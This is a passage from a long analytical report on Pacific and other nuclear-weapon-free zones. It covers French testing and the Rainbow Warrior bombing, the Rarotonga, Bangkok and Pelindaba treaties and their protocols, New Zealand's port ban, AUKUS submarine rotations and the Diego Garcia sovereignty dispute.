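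Even so, Australia and New Zealand gained a legally binding French commitment in place of a policy that a later president could have dropped. France never tested in the atmosphere again, but the two countries won no limit on underground tests, which France began in June 1975.

### The Rainbow Warrior

On the night of 10 July 1985, French secret agents used two bombs to sink the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship owned by the environmental group Greenpeace, in Auckland harbour. The ship was preparing to lead a protest voyage to Moruroa. A photographer, Fernando Pereira, drowned.

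New Zealand police caught two of the agents within days, and France denied responsibility until September, when Prime Minister Laurent Fabius admitted that the agents had acted on orders. The defence minister resigned. New Zealand sentenced the two agents to ten years in prison for manslaughter, and France put pressure on New Zealand's exports. In 1986 the UN secretary-general settled the dispute by requiring France to apologise, pay seven million US dollars and stop opposing sales of New Zealand butter in Europe. The agents were to spend three years at a French military base in Polynesia, but France took both of them home early.

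The bombing damaged France's reputation far more than the tests had, and it hardened opinion in New Zealand for a generation. But it did not slow the programme, and France carried out about eight tests a year for the rest of the decade.

### The Treaty of Rarotonga

The South Pacific Forum, the region's association of independent and self-governing states, opened its treaty for signature at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands less than four weeks after the bombing. Officials had drafted most of it before the attack. New Zealand had first proposed a zone in 1975, and Australia had revived the idea in 1983. Eight Forum members signed on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

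Members of the treaty may not make, acquire, possess or control any nuclear explosive device, and they must keep anyone else from stationing or testing one on their territory. The ban includes devices for peaceful purposes, which avoids the argument that divided Latin America. Members also may not dump radioactive waste at sea within the zone, a rule adopted in response to Japanese plans to dump waste in the Pacific. The zone runs from Australia's west coast to the edge of the Latin American zone, and from the equator to the Antarctic Treaty area, according to Atomic Archive's *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1985)*.

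None of this stopped France, which was not a member. No member wanted to test nuclear weapons, so the treaty's own ban on testing forbade something that nobody bound by it was going to do. The Forum therefore aimed three protocols at the outside powers. Their texts are in the Pacific Islands Forum's *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty Protocol 1* (1986) and its companion documents:

- Under Protocol 1, France, Britain and the United States agree not to make, station or test nuclear explosive devices in their territories inside the zone.
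- Under Protocol 2, all five nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use such devices against the treaty's members, or against territories that Protocol 1 covers.
- Under Protocol 3, the same five states promise not to test anywhere in the zone, which includes the open ocean.

Outside powers can leave any of the protocols on three months' notice if they decide that "extraordinary events" have put their supreme interests at risk. The treaty's own members can leave only if another member commits a serious breach, and must give a year's notice. The drafters probably accepted this imbalance because they thought no nuclear power would sign otherwise.

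Vanuatu thought the treaty was too weak and refused to sign. Its prime minister, Walter Lini, wanted a zone free of everything nuclear. The treaty let each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, and it did not affect American military communications bases in Australia or stop Australia from exporting uranium. The Solomon Islands shared some of these objections and did not sign until 1987. Australia had led the drafting and wanted to protect its alliance with the United States, so critics had good reason to say that the treaty restricted France much more than America. But a stricter treaty would probably have lost Australia, the zone's largest member. Vanuatu finally signed in September 1995, eleven days after France resumed testing, according to the dates in IW:LEARN.

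The Soviet Union and China, which had no territory in the region, signed Protocols 2 and 3 within a few months of their opening in December 1986 and ratified them in 1988 and 1989. The United States and Britain stayed out for a decade because of French testing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *South Pacific Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty (Treaty of Rarotonga)*. French testing was only part of the reason, at least in Washington, where the Reagan administration also said in 1987 that the spread of such zones would undermine deterrence elsewhere.

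### The last six tests

President François Mitterrand suspended French testing in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had announced its own moratorium the previous October and France's green parties had just done well in regional elections. The pause lasted three years. In May 1995, when the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, France agreed to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing until a global test ban was ready, as The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events* records.

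On 13 June, five weeks after that promise, the newly elected president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests, to start in September and finish by the following May. He said France would then sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. The government gave two main technical reasons. It wanted to confirm that a new submarine warhead worked and to collect data for computer simulations that would let France maintain its weapons without exploding them.

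The reaction was far larger than in the 1970s. After the first test, on 5 September, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the international airport. Australia barred the French company Dassault from bidding to supply training jets, and the Forum suspended its formal dialogue with France. Shoppers in Australia, Japan and northern Europe boycotted French wine. Exporters lost sales, but the French economy suffered little, since Australia and New Zealand together bought less than one per cent of French exports. Opposition from France's European partners may have worried Chirac more. Ten of the other fourteen members of the European Union supported a UN resolution deploring the tests.

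New Zealand also went back to the International Court of Justice, whose 1974 judgment had allowed it to ask for a new examination if anything affected the judgment's "basis". New Zealand argued in August 1995 that underground tests could contaminate the sea and that France had to assess the environmental risk before testing. Australia and four island states tried to join the case. On 22 September the Court rejected the request by twelve votes to three. It held that the 1974 judgment rested on France's promise to end atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could reopen it (*Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995*, 1995).

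Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, arguing that New Zealand was making the same complaint in 1995 as it had in 1973, about radioactive contamination from French explosions in the Pacific. He thought the Court would not have treated France's move to underground testing as the end of the matter in 1974 if it had known what scientists had learned since. His reading fits New Zealand's motives better, but the 1974 judgment supports the majority because it deliberately defined the dispute as one about atmospheric tests. That narrow definition had let the Court avoid a hard question in 1974, and it now left New Zealand without a case. New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, said the Court had decided on "purely technical grounds", Andrew Kelly reported for Reuters.

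France carried out the sixth of eight planned tests on 27 January 1996. Two days later Chirac announced that there would be no more, ending the series about four months early. On 25 March, France, Britain and the United States signed all three Rarotonga protocols in Fiji. France ratified them that September, and Britain a year later.

### How much did the pressure matter?

The move underground in 1974 is the hardest part to judge. France said that its weapons programme had reached a stage where underground testing was possible, and this was more than an excuse. Its engineers had to learn to drill deep shafts into the volcanic rock under a coral atoll, and they were ready to fire the first shot within a year of the announcement, so they had probably begun preparing before June 1974. On the other hand, France had already tested underground 13 times in the Sahara by 1966, so it knew how to do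 it, but chose to spend eight more years exploding bombs in the open air in Polynesia.

China, a rough comparison, had also refused to sign the 1963 treaty, but no neighbours took it to court or sent frigates to its test site, and it kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. China's weapons programme was younger and poorer, so the difference could be entirely technical. The wording and delivery of the French statements point more clearly to outside pressure. France sent the announcement directly to the two governments that were suing it, a few weeks before they were due in court, and its defence minister later dropped the qualifying phrase from the note to New Zealand. Regional pressure probably brought the end of atmospheric testing forward somewhat. It was probably decisive in getting France to promise the change publicly, which the Court could then treat as binding.

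The evidence that the region ended testing altogether is weaker. France carried out about fifty tests after the Rarotonga treaty opened for signature. France's 1992 moratorium followed Moscow's and came as the Cold War ended, when new warheads seemed less urgent. The final series had an end date from the beginning because France wanted its data before the global test ban was ready to sign, and Chirac set that date before the biggest protests began. China faced much less protest but stopped in July 1996, six months after France. The test-ban negotiations explain why both countries stopped in the same year, which a campaign aimed mainly at France does not.

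The 1995 protests can explain, at most, why France stopped at six tests rather than eight, but French officials said six had given them the data they needed. Both explanations may be true, because scientists rarely turn down extra data unless opposition makes it difficult to collect. The Federation of American Scientists credits Pacific protests "in part" for the end of testing, which is reasonable if it means a small part.

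The end of the Cold War and the test-ban talks were, however, partly connected to the region's campaign. In August 1995, while facing criticism over its planned tests, France backed a test ban with no exception for very small explosions. The United States took the same position the next day. When India blocked the finished text in Geneva a year later, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Pacific governments thus helped to build the global rule that gave France a deadline for ending its tests. Computer simulation, which is harder to connect to them, made a permanent end to testing acceptable to the French military. Without it, Chirac would have found it much harder to promise one.

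The region most clearly influenced what happened after the last test. In October 1995, with the series still under way, France, Britain and the United States announced that they would sign the Rarotonga protocols in the first half of 1996. Their *Joint Statement by France, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1996) presented the signing as support for the zone and a boost for the test-ban talks. France told the UN's disarmament conference much the same (United Nations, 1996). Neither text mentioned the protests, but France badly needed to repair its relations in the Pacific, and the Forum already had a finished agreement for it to sign.

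Protocol 3 to the Treaty of Rarotonga has mattered more than expected in 1996, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. That treaty needs ratifications from 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. France has ratified it, but Protocol 3 already binds France in full and covers underground tests, which the 1974 judgment does not. France gave up little by signing the protocol, since it no longer needed to test. A future government could withdraw on three months' notice, but to resume testing in the Pacific it would have to rebuild the dismantled test site and justify its decision to the whole region.

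### Why the United States has not ratified

French testing stopped being an obstacle to American ratification in 1996, but President Bill Clinton never sent the protocols to the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. In 1999 the Senate rejected the global test ban. President Barack Obama later submitted the protocols and told senators that they would require no change in American law, policy or practice. The Senate has not voted on them.

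Protocol 2 would turn a policy of not using nuclear weapons against the zone's members into a legal duty, and many senators dislike any treaty that narrows a president's nuclear options. Others worry about the Navy's freedom to move through the Pacific, although NTI notes that the treaty lets each member decide whether to allow port visits and transit. The larger reason for the resistance is probably that nobody in Washington has much to gain from ratification. Finding 67 votes for an arms control treaty takes months of a president's attention, and the United States has no plans to test in the South Pacific or to threaten Fiji. Pacific governments keep asking the United States to ratify, but they have no American tests in the zone to campaign against, as they did with France.

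## How much military activity does a zone rule out?

The Treaty of Rarotonga gives American senators little reason to worry about the Navy's freedom of movement. Ships carrying nuclear weapons can cross the whole zone and dock in port if the host government agrees. The other zone treaties allow roughly the same. New Zealand banned such visits through domestic law and lost its alliance with the United States as a result. Australia has no such ban, and from the early 2030s the American submarines that use its ports may carry nuclear missiles.

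### Stationing and visiting

All five treaties ban members from hosting another country's nuclear weapons, but none requires them to keep out visiting ships and aircraft that carry such weapons.

| Treaty | Hosting | Visits and transit |
|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Bans storage, installation and deployment by anyone | Not mentioned, so each government decides |
| Rarotonga | Bans stationing, including transport on land | Each member decides |
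| Bangkok | Bans stationing | Each member decides, after receiving notice |
| Pelindaba | Bans stationing, including transport on land | Each member decides, without prejudice to the treaty's purposes |
| Central Asia | Bans stationing | Each member decides, even for transit by land, without prejudice to the treaty's purposes |

The *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1985) defines stationing broadly, to cover storage, installation, deployment and transport over land. But Article 5 lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships to its ports and foreign aircraft to its airfields and airspace. It sets no limit on how long a visit may last.

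A regional treaty cannot take away outside countries' navigation rights, and Article 2 of the Rarotonga treaty expressly preserves them. A coastal state controls who enters its ports, but foreign warships have a right of innocent passage through its territorial waters, which reach up to 12 nautical miles from shore, as long as they keep moving and do nothing threatening. Farther out, every country may sail freely. Most of the ocean within the zone's boundaries is therefore open to submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

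The treaty does not cover missile tests either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that China fired a ballistic missile into the zone in July 2026, and that New Zealand, which had received a few hours' notice, drew attention to where it was aimed. The treaty's definition of a nuclear explosive device excludes any delivery vehicle that can be separated from its warhead, so a missile flight without a nuclear explosion does not break the testing ban that China accepted.

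Members could have set a common rule for ports, airfields and airspace, but they wanted different things. Australia wanted American ships to keep visiting under ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Patrick and Dorling (2025), in *Government playing word games with nuclear weapons*, write that the drafters allowed visits partly for this reason. In other zones, the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, and several Central Asian states have one with Russia. None of the five treaties forbids such alliances, or stops a member from relying on an ally's nuclear weapons as long as the weapons stay outside its territory.

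A ban on transit would also have been almost impossible to check. Since the 1950s the United States has refused to confirm or deny whether a particular ship or aircraft is carrying nuclear weapons. American officials say the policy keeps enemies from knowing which ships to attack first. It also helps allied governments, which can tell voters they have no reason to think a visiting ship is nuclear-armed. Britain followed the same policy during the Falklands War. A government that bans nuclear weapons from its ports but accepts this policy has to trust that visiting ships are not carrying them.

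### New Zealand closes its ports

David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's election in July 1984 after promising to keep out both nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships. Lange hoped to do this without leaving ANZUS. The United States looked for a ship both governments could accept and proposed a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. The ship ran on oil and probably had no nuclear weapons aboard, but it could fire nuclear depth charges, and Washington would not say whether it was carrying any. New Zealand rejected the visit in early February 1985 but offered to accept a type of frigate that was not equipped for nuclear weapons. Washington refused because agreeing would have shown it was willing to sort its ships into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

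The United States then cancelled joint exercises and cut off much of the military intelligence it had shared with New Zealand. In August 1986 it formally suspended its obligation under ANZUS to defend the country.

New Zealand's parliament turned the policy into law in June 1987. Under the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device. The prime minister can rely on New Zealand's own intelligence and on public information, so the ship's government does not have to confirm or deny what it carries. The Act also bans nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports, but it respects the right of innocent passage. The Rarotonga treaty, which New Zealand had signed six months after turning the *Buchanan* away, neither required nor prohibited this law.

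The dispute hurt New Zealand's armed forces most. They lost regular training with the American military and came to depend more on Australia, which kept its own defence ties with both countries. American and New Zealand signals-intelligence agencies kept working together. The United States imposed no trade sanctions, although some New Zealanders blame the dispute for their country's failure to get a free-trade agreement like the one Australia signed in 2004. Nobody threatened to attack New Zealand in these years, so it is hard to say how much the lost guarantee mattered. Voters evidently found the losses acceptable, and by 1990 the conservative National Party, which had opposed the Act, was promising to keep it.

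New Zealand's ban had little effect on American deployments, because the Navy had little need for the country's ports. Washington was more worried that Japan, Australia or a European ally would follow. In 1988 Denmark's parliament voted to remind visiting warships of the country's own ban on nuclear weapons, but after American objections and a snap election the government settled for a milder compromise. The American response to New Zealand may have discouraged other allies, though most wanted American protection too much to risk a similar ban anyway.

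President George H. W. Bush removed the original cause of the quarrel in September 1991, when he announced that the Navy would take tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, off its surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and he wanted Moscow to withdraw and secure its own tactical weapons while the government there could still order it. There is no sign that New Zealand influenced him.

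Even so, no American warship visited New Zealand for another 25 years. The ban on nuclear power still excluded aircraft carriers and submarines, and Washington did not want to reward the Act by sending a destroyer that complied with it. Military cooperation recovered before ship visits resumed. In October 2016 Prime Minister John Key approved a visit by the destroyer USS *Sampson* for the New Zealand navy's 75th anniversary, and the ship came that November. New Zealand had not changed the Act, so in a narrow sense it won the dispute. But the visit was possible only because the United States had removed nuclear weapons from such ships for its own reasons. According to *Is Australia in breach of the south Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty?* (Fry, 2026), the US Navy is now developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for surface ships and attack submarines. A future prime minister may therefore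 find it harder to judge whether a visiting ship carries nuclear weapons.

### Australia hosts its ally

Australia relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and it hosts installations that would help the United States fight a nuclear war. The joint facility at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, collects signals intelligence and relays data from satellites that detect missile launches. A transmitter at North West Cape sends messages to submerged submarines. The Rarotonga treaty restricts neither facility. Its members promise not to help anyone make or acquire a nuclear device, but unlike members of the Latin American zone, they do not promise not to take part in using one.

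The United States has also sent bombers to Australia since the early 1980s. In September 2026 a task force of B-52s, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, operated from the Tindal air base in the Northern Territory. Australia's defence department told the Senate in 2023 that the treaty did not prevent such visits, and that successive governments had respected the American policy of neither confirming nor denying whether nuclear weapons are aboard.

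Fry calls this disingenuous. He argues that the United States now treats Tindal as a forward base for fighting a war, and that this suggests "a high probability" that the bombers are nuclear-armed. His evidence about the base is good, but the conclusion does not follow from it. B-52s armed with conventional missiles would have many uses in a war with China, and the United States ended routine flights with nuclear weapons aboard in 1968. It became a national scandal in 2007 when a crew unknowingly flew six nuclear missiles across the country.

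The submarines raise a more serious problem. The United States plans to rotate up to four attack submarines, and Britain one, through HMAS *Stirling*, a naval base near Perth. The Australian Submarine Agency's *New supports established for submarine rotational force* (2026) describes the boats as conventionally armed, which is true for now. But Congress has required the Navy to begin limited deployment of the new nuclear missile by September 2032, and the Virginia-class submarines that will use *Stirling* are due to carry it.

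In *Television Interview, ABC 730* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026), Pat Conroy, Australia's minister for defence industry, was asked about this in July 2026 and replied that the American rotation would end in the early 2030s, so the dates would barely overlap. *US subs to be 'enduring' in Australia, Pentagon confirms* (Koziol, 2026) reports that he soon had to retract that, and that the Pentagon called the American presence "enduring". Conroy also would not say whether Washington would always tell Australia about nuclear weapons on a visiting submarine, but he said that the treaty bans weapons "carried through" Australia as well as weapons based there, and that the United States respects this.

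Conroy's reading is stricter than the treaty, which lets Australia decide whether to allow visits, and it is hard to reconcile with the defence department's 2023 statement. If his reading is now government policy, Australia has adopted New Zealand's ban on nuclear weapons in port without a procedure for applying it.

Patrick and Dorling suspect that the government says "rotational" to avoid saying "stationed". If the submarines carried nuclear missiles, the wording of the treaty would probably support the critics. Each boat might stay for only a few weeks, but the treaty defines stationing to include deployment, and a continuing force with its own maintenance facilities and housing for hundreds of American personnel is a deployment in any ordinary sense. The government could answer that each boat is a visitor and that Article 5 sets no time limit on visits. An Australian court might have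 to decide between these readings, because a 1986 law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to help station a nuclear device in the country. There is nothing to prosecute until the missiles arrive, because the treaty restricts the weapons and not the submarines.

### Are nuclear-powered submarines allowed?

Australia also plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines for its own navy under AUKUS, the partnership it announced with Britain and the United States in September 2021. These boats would have a reactor for propulsion and carry only conventional weapons. The plan was still going ahead in late 2026:

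- Australia expects to receive three Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s. The three defence ministers agreed in mid-2026 that all of them would be used boats, rather than a mix of new and used, as Kent (2026), in *U.S. Commits to Sale of 3 In-Service Virginia Nuclear Subs to Australia*, reported.
- Australia should complete its first home-built submarine, to a British design, in the early 2040s.
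- The ministers named USS *Colorado* in October 2026 as the first American boat in the rotation, starting in late 2027. Their statement, printed in Seapower Magazine's *USS Colorado to be First Sub for Submarine Rotational Force* (2026), promises to respect Australia's obligations under the Rarotonga treaty. The *Colorado* had finished a maintenance period at *Stirling* by 1 December, according to Ceder (2026), in *USS Colorado completes maintenance at HMAS Stirling, paving way for SRF-West*.

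New Zealand has stayed out of the submarine project because of its nuclear-free policy, according to DW's *China's foreign minister begins New Zealand, Australia tour*.

China's foreign ministry spokesman immediately complained that Australia was bringing in submarine technology "of strategic and military value", according to The Diplomat's *Does AUKUS Violate the Pledge of a Nuclear-Free South Pacific?* (2021). The ministry has since maintained that the project violates the "purposes" of the Rarotonga treaty. Australia and its partners reply in the Australian Embassy, Vienna's *Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (2025) that the treaty does not prohibit nuclear propulsion.

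The wording supports Australia. The treaty bans nuclear explosive devices, which do not include reactors. For nuclear material, it requires the same IAEA safeguards as the NPT, and the standard safeguards agreement lets a country take material out of normal inspection for a military use other than weapons. Lawyers can use a treaty's purpose to interpret an unclear term, but not to add a ban that the drafters left out. Governments understood the treaty's limits at the time. Vanuatu refused to sign in 1985 because the zone would not be free of everything nuclear.

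China has a better argument under the NPT. No nuclear-weapon state has given submarine reactors fuelled with weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, and a less trustworthy government might later use the precedent to keep uranium away from inspectors. The AUKUS partners answer that the fuel will arrive in sealed units and would need chemical processing, in plants Australia does not have, before anyone could use it in a bomb. They have also agreed not to transfer any fuel until Australia and the IAEA settle on special inspection arrangements. Australia and the agency began formal talks in 2023 and were still negotiating in May 2025.

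### What the zone still prevents

A sceptic can point out that the South Pacific zone permits nearly everything the United States wants to do there. The United States did not store nuclear weapons in Australia before 1985, so the ban on hosting them did not require it to withdraw any. The zone ends at the edge of Australia's territorial sea off Perth, so a submarine leaving *Stirling* is soon outside it. The other members also could not easily prove a breach, because warships are immune from foreign inspection. They can take a complaint to a committee, which decides by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. According to PINA's *The spirit of the Rarotonga Treaty* (2026), the members met only once in the treaty's first forty years, in 2020, and called a second meeting for 8 December 2026.

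The best argument for the zone is that it stops Australia from hosting US nuclear weapons, as South Korea did until 1991 and several NATO countries still do. However worried Australia becomes about China, it has no general right to leave the treaty. The ban also limits military operations, because without nuclear weapons stored at Tindal or *Stirling*, bombers would have to bring them from elsewhere in a crisis, and submarines could not reload with them in port.

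The zone therefore limits storage of nuclear weapons, though the limit binds Australia more than the United States. It does very little by itself to restrict visits. A member that wants to keep nuclear-armed ships out needs a law like New Zealand's and a government willing to apply it to an ally. Australia has neither, and after 2032 it may not be able to tell the public whether the submarines at *Stirling* are carrying nuclear missiles.

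## Why have nuclear powers held back from the Southeast Asian, African and Central Asian protocols?

Visiting warships have also caused disputes in the Southeast Asian zone, directly north of Australia. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) opened the Bangkok Treaty for signature in December 1995, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states has joined its protocol. All five have signed the African and Central Asian protocols, and all but the United States have ratified them. They raised similar objections in all three regions, but the African and Central Asian members let them attach conditions when they joined. ASEAN has so far refused to allow this.

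### A zone that reaches out to sea

ASEAN's five founders declared in 1971 that they wanted to make Southeast Asia a "Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality", and they came to see a nuclear-weapon-free zone as a step towards it. The idea made little progress during the Cold War, when the United States opposed it and had large bases in the Philippines. The United States gave up the last of those bases in 1992, and ASEAN finished the treaty in 1995. *Why China Supports the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (Hoang, 2023) argues that the founders' wish to keep outside powers at a distance survived in the treaty's two most disputed features, the area it covers and the promise nuclear powers are asked to make.

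Article 2 applies the treaty and its protocol to the members' territory, continental shelves and exclusive economic zones. In an exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state has the rights to the fish, oil and gas but cannot close the water to foreign ships. Most governments think foreign navies may operate freely in these zones. According to Hoang, about twenty governments, including those of China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, disagree and restrict foreign military activity there. The Western powers feared the treaty would strengthen the minority view.

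ASEAN's answer is in the same article, which preserves every state's rights under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, including freedom of the high seas and the right of passage. That is a good answer to the complaint about navigation, but the protocol has a further problem. A nuclear power that signs the original text promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any member or anywhere within the zone. A submarine that fired a nuclear missile from Indonesia's exclusive economic zone at a target on another continent would break this promise, as would a destroyer that dropped a nuclear depth charge on an enemy submarine there. Unlike the non-use promises in other zones, which protect the members, this one would also protect the nuclear powers from each other across a large stretch of ocean. Their submarines could still sail through the zone but would be of little use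 there as a deterrent, because they would be barred from firing nuclear weapons from it.

The limits of that area are also unclear. China, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei have overlapping claims in the South China Sea, so a nuclear power would not know which waters its promise covered. China also fears that signing might make it appear to accept its neighbours' claims.

*Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, ASEAN's submission to the new UN study of zones, also lists possible restrictions on the passage of nuclear-powered ships among the reasons the powers have given. This objection is weak, because the treaty, like the South Pacific one, does not ban reactors. The provision most relevant to ship propulsion bans dumping radioactive waste at sea. A navy might want to be sure that this does not cover routine reactor discharges, but it does not stop nuclear-powered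 ships from passing through.

The dispute over ports is about whether Article 7, which lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft, takes priority over Article 3, which bans members from letting others station nuclear weapons on their territory. The United States, Britain and France, which do not reveal which of their ships carry nuclear weapons, wanted ASEAN to confirm that it does. NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)* also records American concern about whether the powers that joined the protocol would have the right to be represented before the executive bodies that oversee how the treaty works in practice.

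### The signing that fell through in 2012

Talks in the late 1990s and early 2000s settled none of this. They revived in 2010, when President Obama wanted to strengthen the non-proliferation system and Vietnam and Indonesia, which chaired ASEAN in successive years, pushed for a result. By 2012 ASEAN and the five powers had negotiated a revised protocol that made three changes:

- In the members' exclusive economic zones and on their continental shelves, the powers would have to respect only the ban on dumping radioactive waste.
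- The powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons against the members, and would no longer promise anything about use within the zone.
- The text would confirm that each member may admit foreign ships and aircraft.

China and the ASEAN states agreed to sign a separate memorandum stating that the treaty and protocol would not affect their respective territories, exclusive economic zones and continental shelves.

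ASEAN had given up nearly everything that made its protocol more demanding than the others, leaving the ordinary promise not to attack members with nuclear weapons. The five powers planned to sign the protocol in July 2012, but France, Russia and Britain submitted reservations shortly before the date. According to Hoang, some of the French and British reservations preserved the right of self-defence, while others would have let a power reconsider its promise towards a member that left the NPT, broke its non-proliferation duties or developed other weapons of mass destruction.

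Some of these conditions weaken the treaty's protection more than others. A member that built its own bomb would already have broken the treaty, so it would have little reason to object to losing that protection. The self-defence exception is much wider, since almost every government that goes to war says it is acting in self-defence.

Russia's reservation caused the most trouble. Russia would not consider itself bound if a Southeast Asian state let in foreign ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. It regards such visits as incompatible with nuclear-free status, and had said so when it ratified the South Pacific protocols. But Article 7 expressly allows the visits, and the Western powers had just negotiated a text that confirmed this. American warships regularly call at ports in Singapore and the Philippines, and the United States will not say whether they carry nuclear weapons. Russia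 could therefore have decided on its own that its promise to either country had lapsed, and neither country could have proved otherwise.

ASEAN put off the signing because some members objected to some of the reservations and others objected to all of them. Russia had in effect asked members to give up a choice that the United States, Britain and France insisted they keep, so no redrafting of the port-visit clause would have satisfied both sides.

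### China offers to go first

China has said since 1999 that it is ready to sign the Southeast Asian protocol. For most of that time ASEAN would not let it, because the members wanted all five nuclear powers to sign together and feared losing their leverage over the rest. They still held to this "package deal" in August 2022. In July 2023 their foreign ministers agreed to explore letting individual powers sign if they first gave a formal written assurance that they would do so without reservations.

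In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said China had committed to signing without reservations once the documents were ready, as The Jakarta Post's *Malaysia says China ready to sign SEA nuclear weapons-free treaty* (2025) reported. China's foreign ministry said only that it was in touch with ASEAN and willing to take the lead. Mohamad added that two or three other nuclear powers, which he did not name, had asked to restart talks, according to The Sun Malaysia's *China ready to sign SEANWFZ treaty without conditions, says FM*. Britain and France are the most likely candidates. Britain had told the United Nations in May that it hoped to sign "at the earliest opportunity". VietnamPlus' *ASEAN conducts technical review relating to SEANWFZ protocol* reported that, according to a senior Malaysian official, ASEAN was studying how the powers might join and whether they might attach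 reservations.

China, Russia and the Western powers do not appear to have signed the Southeast Asian protocol by early December 2026. In October 2025, ASEAN (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was still exploring the possibility of individual signatures. By the following May, ASEAN (2026) had dropped the word "explore", and its leaders invited any power that met the two conditions to sign. They also asked their experts to look for ways to resolve the remaining differences with the others. Yet on 20 July the zone's commission was still reviewing progress in the discussions about signing, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting* (2026). Chinese and ASEAN leaders met again in Manila on 16 November. The state newspaper's headline, Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA,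 AI co-op* (2026), is about trade and artificial intelligence, but a signing that China had sought for 27 years would surely have been the headline instead.

The delay is odd if China really has no conditions. It may be partly explained by the memorandum on territorial claims that has always come with China's offer. The memorandum is a separate document that both sides would sign, but it works much like a reservation. ASEAN must also decide whether China should sign the original protocol or the revised one. Hoang favours the revised text, since the other four powers will never accept the original and having two versions in force would complicate any later negotiation.

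The revised protocol would require China to give up almost nothing, because China already promises never to use nuclear weapons first and never to use them against countries that have none. The original would restrict it more. China bases its missile submarines at Yulin, on Hainan island in the South China Sea, and they are noisy enough that they have to stay fairly close to home. If a submarine in waters that Vietnam or the Philippines also claims launched its missiles in retaliation for an American nuclear attack, China would have kept its no-first-use policy but still used nuclear weapons within the zone. Under the memorandum, Beijing could reply that the waters are Chinese and therefore outside the zone.

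Hoang thinks China also hopes to make it harder for other powers to operate nuclear forces near its coast. If the United States, Britain and France observed the original terms, their submarines could not fire from much of the sea south of China, which would make China's own submarines safer. But Hoang considers this extremely unlikely, and a Chinese signature would not bind them. The military benefit is therefore mostly hypothetical, and the diplomatic benefit better explains China's enthusiasm. As the only nuclear power to have joined, China could contrast itself with the United States whenever an American submarine entered the region. It already used the zone this way in 2025, when it told the United Nations that the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines would undermine ASEAN's efforts.

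ASEAN would gain something from a Chinese signature whatever China's motives. Its members would have a legally binding promise from the nearest nuclear power, whose arsenal is growing quickly, and the other nuclear powers would face some pressure to follow. The memorandum is risky because, although on paper it protects both sides' claims equally, China claims around 90% of the South China Sea and has the navy to act on that claim. The Philippines, which won an international arbitration against China's claims in 2016, has good reason to read the wording carefully.

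### Africa and Diego Garcia

African leaders first called for a nuclear-free continent in 1964, after France began testing in the Sahara. They could not complete a treaty while South Africa had a secret arsenal, which it dismantled around the end of apartheid. The Treaty of Pelindaba, named after the site of South Africa's main nuclear research centre, opened for signature in Cairo on 11 April 1996.

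Under Protocol I, the five powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against members, and under Protocol II they promise not to test them in the zone. Protocol III is open only to France and Spain, which would apply the treaty's rules to their own territories there. France has joined it, while Spain has not and considers its existing commitments sufficient.

Britain is not listed in Protocol III because of a dispute over who owns the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Britain separated them from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and removed the inhabitants so that the United States could build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritius never accepted this. The African negotiators included the islands on the map in the treaty's first annex, which shows where the treaty applies. Listing Britain in Protocol III would have conceded that the islands were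 British, so the negotiators instead stated in a footnote that Diego Garcia appears "without prejudice to the question of sovereignty".

Britain and the United States took the footnote to mean that the base was outside the treaty. When Britain signed Protocols I and II, it declared that it did not accept the islands' inclusion in the zone without its consent and that it took on no obligations there. The United States said that its forces on Diego Garcia would not have to change anything they did. But the footnote leaves sovereignty open, which let each side sign without giving up its position, and if the islands are Mauritian they are inside the zone.

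The other four powers signed in April. Russia signed that November and attached a statement that it would not treat the islands as nuclear-weapon-free territory as long as a nuclear power had a base there and other powers considered themselves free of obligations there. It kept this position when it ratified in 2011. The African states thus have no clear promise from Britain or the United States to keep nuclear weapons off Diego Garcia, or from Russia to refrain from attacking it with them.

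The International Court of Justice advised in 2019 that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. In May 2025 Britain signed an agreement to recognise Mauritian sovereignty over all of them, in exchange for the right to run Diego Garcia for 99 years at an average cost of about £101 million a year. The transfer takes effect only after both countries ratify the agreement. President Donald Trump's administration welcomed it at first, but in January 2026 Trump called it an act of "great stupidity", which put ratification in doubt.

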